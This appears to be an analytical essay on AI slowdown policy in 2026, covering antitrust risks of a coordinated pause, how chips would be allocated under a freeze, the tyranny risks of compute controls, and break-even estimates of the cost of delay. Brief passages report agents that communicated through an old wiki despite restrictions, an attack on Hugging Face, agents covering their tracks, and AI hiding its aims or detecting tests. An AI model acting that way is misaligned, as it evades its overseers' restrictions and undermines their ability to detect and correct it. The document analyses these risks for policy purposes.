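The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat the most obvious of these, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by whether they harm competition more than they help it. Companies compete on quality as well as price, so an agreement to improve products more slowly can break the law. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled.

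Companies that agree to limit competition may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price because it thought price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

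The companies would face less antitrust risk if they only shared test results or warned each other about dangerous behavior, since nobody would have to hold a product back. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) raises the concern that fear of antitrust law may deter even this cooperation. A pause is legally riskier, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent one.

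In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, "or at least enable" them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let rivals talk without fear of prosecution, but it might not protect an agreed speed limit, which his plan includes. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a much wider exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

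Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. He is right about much of that work, because a company can admit evaluators, publish its test results or delay its own model without anyone's agreement, but a joint limit on speed requires other companies to agree.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

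The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and it may not need to, given the engineers' case.

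They still have to prove an agreement existed. Praising a competitor's essay is not obviously a commitment, and each company is free to slow down by itself. Their best evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But that work could have been on testing, which is easier to defend. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling in the case by early December 2026.

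The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't favor faster AI. He told Huamani that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between companies controlled its safety. Dave Karpf makes a similar complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks a race between a few unrestrained companies is the worst arrangement, but he doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning.

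Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is wary too. Giving his personal opinion, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). But there is some interest in Congress, where senators tried earlier in 2026 to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse".

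In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies should get special antitrust protection. Most of those quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that keep out competitors. Another wanted direct regulation of AI, saying developers had shown that their incentives do not protect the public. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber did not name the respondents or tally their answers, so the quotes show the range of opinion better than they show how common each view was.

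Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for joint safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks the companies have more room for such work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). If guidance weren't enough, Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks, as an article in Lawfare proposes.

For an actual slowdown, a law is better than an antitrust waiver. If Congress required every developer to wait before using a new model in research, the companies would be obeying a statute, not a private agreement. They could lobby for it together, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government. A law would also bind Meta, whose chief executive has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The antitrust objection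 is therefore a good argument against the negotiated framework that the five state legislators requested, but a poor one against Amodei's later bill.

### Owners and newcomers under a freeze

A public law can still favor the companies that are already large. If governments froze the number of AI chips, the five companies that own most of them would keep theirs, and those chips would become more valuable because nobody could make more. A newcomer would have to rent or buy chips from an existing owner.

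Under a freeze, OpenAI and Anthropic would be in a weaker position than their size suggests, because they rent nearly all their computing power, some of it from companies that build competing models. When a contract ended, the owner could raise the price or use the chips itself. Data center owners would benefit most, not the two developers that have campaigned hardest for a slowdown.

Slower growth would leave much more room for newcomers than a freeze. If the world's stock started at 20 million chips and grew 20% a year, it would reach about 50 million in five years. If none wore out, 60% of those chips would be new. Who benefited would depend on how governments handed them out.

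| How governments allocate new chips | Companies with large stocks | Newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to current holdings | Keep their share indefinitely | Get none |
| By auction | Keep their old chips and pay for new ones | Can bid, but against much richer companies |
| With some reserved for small developers and universities | Lose some of their share | Get a guaranteed supply |
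| With a maximum for each owner | Have to stop buying, or sell | Face less competition for chips |

Letting each owner replace its worn-out chips one for one has the same effect as allocating new chips in proportion to current holdings, though it sounds neutral. An auction would at least let the public collect some of the profit that scarcity creates.

A cap on training runs is better for newcomers in one respect. Renting chips for the draft treaty's largest legal run, 10^24 FLOP, would cost about $1.9 million, so many startups could afford to train a model as large as the cap allows. But SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could do about 14,000 such runs a year, while a startup with 1,000 H100s could do nine, so SpaceXAI would have far more chances to discover a better method. Companies that trained larger models before the cap could also keep using them, and no newcomer could legally train one as large.

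Amodei's waiting period could make power less concentrated, so that part of his plan is hard to describe as regulatory capture. If the wait covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait does, the leader would have to wait while its followers caught up.

### Control of the world's chips

Whoever allocated the chips would have great power over everyone who needed them. A specialist in AI computing who was one of the US government's main advisers on chip export controls has argued online that this power could be more dangerous than the AI it was meant to restrain. The argument runs as follows:

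1. Some proposals to slow AI would put the world's supply of computing power under strict control.
2. Whoever ran that system would be very powerful, because the controls would be severe and the chips are so important.
3. Leaders could use the system to keep themselves in power permanently, and the danger is greater while democracies are weakening.
4. A permanent tyranny could involve so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction.
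5. Severe controls might therefore add more risk than they remove.

The adviser personally believes that they would. Whether that is right depends on quantities nobody has measured, but an example shows how they trade off. Suppose controls on chips would cut the risk of extinction from Hubinger's estimate of 10% to 5%. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the controls are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of tyranny by less than five percentage points, or less than two and a half if tyranny is twice as bad.

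The comparison should count only the risk of tyranny that the controls add. Amodei worries that a dictator or a rogue company could use powerful AI to seize power, and an unrestricted race might make that more likely.

Supporters of chip controls often compare them to controls on uranium, which have not made the world a dictatorship. The adviser replies that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that a power plant uses it for electricity without monitoring the plant's customers. AI chips have many legitimate uses. The adviser spent months looking for a way to detect dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there was probably none.

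This is a serious problem for the draft treaty, which would leave millions of chips running and send inspectors to check what they compute. A limit on production would need less surveillance, because officials would inspect a few factories and would not need to see what any customer did. It would still give somebody the power to ration chips. The adviser accepts some milder measures, including certain export controls and rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

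The objection gets stronger the longer a slowdown lasts, because governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters as algorithms improved. One reader of the adviser's argument concluded that a lasting worldwide ban would need a global authority with its own AI to process surveillance data and the ability to win a nuclear war against any country that refused. The adviser agreed that this was a risk, though not with every detail. A slowdown of a few years, confined to large data centers, would not need such an authority.

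### Safeguards against abuse

Dividing control between several governments is the most obvious safeguard, but the details matter a great deal. Under Aguirre's plan, large clusters would stop working unless a remote "governor" kept renewing their licenses. Suppose the United States and China each held a key:

- If a license needed both keys, either government could shut down every large cluster in the world by refusing to sign.
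- If a license needed only one key, neither could shut down the other's chips, but each could license its own secret project.

Giving keys to more countries would help keep a slowdown from concentrating power. If nine countries each held a key and a license needed any five, no four countries could license a project by themselves, and five would have to refuse before anyone lost their chips. But Plan A gives the main controls to the United States and China, which protects each from the other but does little to protect other countries from an agreement between the two.

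A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, addresses the fear that temporary controls will become permanent. The protection depends on legislators' willingness to let the power expire. The Patriot Act of 2001 set several American surveillance powers to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing one of them, the power to demand business records. It lapsed for a day in 2015 and did not finally expire until March 2020. A government would still have to defend the controls in public every few years. Sanders's data center moratorium, by contrast, would continue until Congress voted to end it.

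Public research would make it harder for a company or government to build a secret lead, and it would let outsiders judge whether the danger still justified the controls. But it wouldn't help people who understand a method and have no chips to run it, so it addresses the fear of secrecy much better than the fear of rationing.

Zuckerberg's solution is to give as many people as possible access to powerful AI, and under Plan A companies would also keep selling models worldwide. This would spread the benefits of AI, but a model's owner or a government could cut off people who use it over the internet at any time. Anthropic's abandoned plan for hidden limits on outside researchers shows how easily an owner could do this.

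People can keep an open-weight model once they have downloaded it, which makes it a better defense against a government that wants to cut off their access. For the same reason, nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. The largest open models need several expensive chips to run, so most people would still depend on whoever owned those chips.

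## What a delay would cost, and whether the danger justifies it

Even if nobody overtook the countries that slowed down and nobody abused the controls, a slowdown would postpone whatever good advanced AI can do. People who value those benefits highly, or who doubt the danger, think a delay could do more harm than it prevented.

### The benefits a slowdown would postpone

The clearest benefits so far are in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 research papers produced with AI. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls the release a watershed and writes that AI can now make groundbreaking contributions across many areas of mathematics. He also finds the papers badly written and says some are wrong. He thinks it would be naive to say that they had "solved number theory" even if they had solved every problem in the Langlands program, a central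 research program in that field.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) hopes superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. About 170,000 people now die every day. But he doesn't expect systems just short of AGI to reduce deaths quickly, because treatments must pass trials, which take years, and then reach patients around the world. The largest medical benefits he describes therefore depend on an AI that does not yet exist.

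The economic benefits are also mostly forecasts. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Supporters of a slowdown think much of the later growth would come anyway. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that even without further improvement, today's AI would change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years. In his team's Plan A scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s despite the slowdown.

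Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She uses the case to show that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. If the trials would have produced a good vaccine, the case also shows that such caution can lead to many deaths.

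In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets". He still supports a slowdown because he thinks the alternative is an uncontrolled superintelligence rather than an earlier cure for cancer.

### Investors who depend on continued building

A slowdown could also hurt anyone who owns shares. In July 2026, Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of US wealth was in those shares. If they fell 30%, the country would lose about a tenth of its wealth on paper, and many people would spend less.

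If investors want a return of 8% a year, postponing all of a company's profits by one year lowers its value by about 7%. Its share price would fall further if investors expected many more delays, or if the company had large debts or compute contracts it couldn't cancel. A limit on chip production would directly cut chipmakers' sales, while Amodei's waiting period would let companies keep building data centers and selling their existing models.

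Lower share prices do not destroy factories or medicines, but a crash can put people out of work, and the fear of one gives governments a reason to put off any limit. The risk of a crash is a better reason to announce limits early and tighten them gradually than to wait, because each new round of investment exposes more people to a crash.

### The break-even sum

Bostrom objects to critics who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it increases life expectancy whenever

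(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Most supporters of a slowdown want to build it later, so they need to know the harms and benefits of each year of waiting.

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would end all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, and extinction would kill all 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive now, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion), for example from Hubinger's 10% to 9.3%.

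A slower rollout would not change the number of deaths from a delay by much. If the treatments took 20 years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would cause about 3 million more deaths a year for 20 years, which is still 60 million.

| Assumption | Lives lost to a year's delay | Lives lost to extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI ends all death | 60 million | 8.2 billion | 0.7 points |
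| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 8.2 billion | 0.07 points |
| AI ends all death, and the next 1,000 years of births count, at 130 million a year | 60 million | 138 billion | 0.04 points |
| AI ends all death, with the death rate in Bostrom's models | 205 million | 8.2 billion | 2.5 points |

Bostrom's models overstate the harm of a short delay because in them everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. That rate matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it implies more than three times as many deaths in the first year as actually occur.

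The case for hurrying also depends on AI nearly abolishing aging, because the loss from a delay depends on how much longer the people AI saves would live. At a 10% risk that AI kills everyone, a year's delay would give people an expected 820 million more years of life even if it made AI no safer, since everyone would live a year longer in the cases where AI kills them. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths and gave each person saved 20 more years, the delay would lose only about 108 million years. If AI prevented every death and gave each person saved 1,400 more years, the delay would lose about 76 billion.

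Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this stance "all-things-considered", but that it could be one component of a more plausible view. In earlier work, Bostrom found that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction.

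However, a delay that improves safety only slightly would do people alive today more harm than good. If a year of work reduced the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 8 million people, but the delay could lead to up to 60 million deaths.

How long to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. If m is the yearly death rate and the risk shrinks at a continuous rate r, developers maximize the expected number of survivors among people alive today by waiting until the risk has fallen to m/(m + r). The table starts from a 10% risk and assumes that AI ends all death.

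| Share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes | Best wait at the real death rate | Best wait at Bostrom's death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 4 years | None |
| 25% | 5 years | 9 months |
| 50% | 3 years | 18 months |
| 90% | 18 months | 12 months |

Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller models, where waiting is pointless if progress on safety is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. He also finds waiting more attractive if people value the next few decades more than later centuries, or would not risk the life they have for a chance at a much longer one. It is less attractive if life after superintelligence would be much better, or if policy gives priority to people who are badly off now.

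By his reasoning, old and sick people should usually want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy ones. Olle Häggström, who is 58, disagrees. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

Whether a delay is justified depends heavily on how great the danger is to begin with. If it is 10%, a year's delay has to remove only about a fourteenth of it to save as many present lives as it loses. If it is 1%, the delay has to remove nearly three-quarters of it. Below 0.7%, even a year's delay that made AI perfectly safe would lose more lives than it saved, unless AI's benefits were smaller than assumed here or future people were also counted.

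### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will change the world gradually. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They argue that a new AI ability affects the economy slowly because companies have to turn it into products, organizations have to change how they work, and regulators have to adapt.

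In a September 2026 post, Narayanan compares AI research to programming. A year earlier, many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need programmers and release software only moderately faster. He expects that AI researchers will similarly hand over every task they can specify, and that the remaining work will still limit the pace. He adds that science as a whole has been slowing by most measures even as individual researchers have become more productive, and that AI may make this worse by giving everyone similar ideas.

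October's mathematics papers are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though they do not refute it, since the view is mainly about how quickly inventions change society. Mathematical discoveries don't need customers, factories or regulatory approval, and neither does much of the research that improves AI. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe would therefore slow the spread of AI through hospitals far more than its use in developing better models.

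In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that prospect seriously but says he isn't losing sleep over it, because he thinks the obstacles to superintelligence lie largely outside the laboratory.

The incidents of 2026 changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they discuss the attack on Hugging Face and other cases, including OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity.

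They still consider the incidents primarily a security problem. They write that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that extra money would probably do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They also see the incidents as evidence that warnings will come early, because the agents were far from causing serious harm and covered their tracks badly. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent that covered its tracks well would be missing from the record.

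Kapoor and Narayanan favor making society more resilient over restricting AI. In May, they argued that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A cap on computing power would do the first two. They also argue that nuclear controls were enormously expensive even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck for building bombs, and that AI has no comparable bottleneck because rivals can match frontier abilities within months. They are right about existing abilities, but developers still need scarce chips to surpass them.

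Like the companies' critics, they think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that standards for how companies are run should help set the pace of frontier AI development. Narayanan would also regulate fully autonomous self-improvement, which he considers a better target than compute thresholds because it could remove people's remaining points of control. Amodei's proposed speed limit has the same aim.

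The view that AI is a normal technology also implies that a delay would do less harm. If hospitals and businesses will need years to absorb the AI they already have, they would lose little during a one-year pause in frontier development. Someone who accepts this view therefore has less reason to fear AI, but also less reason to hurry its development.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. The distinction matters because superintelligence may be dangerous and still be decades away. In that case, a slowdown now might do little for safety, since researchers would not yet have the dangerous systems to study.

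### Whether extra time makes AI safer

Bostrom thinks safety research will advance at a moderate pace until AGI exists and then speed up sharply, because researchers will be able to test the real system and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. He therefore often favors "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment.

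Amodei gave a similar reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023. But Bostrom's plan requires developers to race until the last moment and then stop, when they would lose the most by stopping. No leading developer could pause for long on its own without losing its lead, so governments would have to prepare an agreement beforehand.

Safety tests would help determine when to end the pause. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stayed the same throughout, a system with an 80% risk would pass five tests in a row only 0.03% of the time, compared with 33% for a system with a 20% risk and 59% for one with a 10% risk. The tests could therefore expose a very dangerous system but could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be even less useful if systems could recognize when they were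 being tested.

Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough, because a capable, misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer had to. Developers might also have to stop and redo their training several times on the way to superintelligence, and making each system safe would take time. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only people did the research. He thinks a few years could plausibly be enough with a billion honest AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted Plan A.

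Very little direct evidence shows how fast alignment research reduces the danger. Pachocki's warning about monitoring suggests that safety is falling behind capabilities at the current pace, and *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until developers agree on safety standards. But nobody has measured how much safer AI would become if capabilities stopped advancing for a year.

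Developers could begin to measure how much a year of safety research helps by training two models of similar ability, one with this year's safety methods and one with last year's, and comparing how often they misbehave. The first months of a slowdown might be especially valuable, because companies could adopt the control methods that Kapoor and Narayanan say already exist. Later gains would depend on discoveries that nobody can schedule. Amodei writes in his essay that "we must make wise use of the time we gain" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*), but a rule that only delayed the next model would not ensure this.

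### Dangers that remain during a delay

Alexander hopes aligned AI would prevent other dangers, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). He argues that as a delay continues, the risk from AI falls while these other risks add up, until waiting longer does more harm than good. He thinks that point would come after decades rather than centuries.

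Suppose dangers other than AI have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing human extinction, and aligned AI would remove them. If the risk from AI starts at 10% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains, humanity is most likely to survive if it waits about 22 years before deploying AI. If the other dangers are ten times as great, the best wait is only about 16 months. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes a similar comparison and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

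Most wars and pandemics would leave survivors, so they have less effect on the calculation for people alive today. A 1% yearly chance of a war that killed a billion people amounts to 10 million expected deaths a year. If AI would prevent that war, the break-even point would rise from 0.7 to about 0.9 percentage points.

AI could also make these dangers worse before it can prevent them. Bostrom warns that systems close to AGI might spread the ability to make biological weapons, control huge swarms of drones, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. He treats this as a reason to keep any pause at that stage short. It is also a reason to slow down before such systems exist, especially if the race to superintelligence could start a world war, as Kokotajlo fears.
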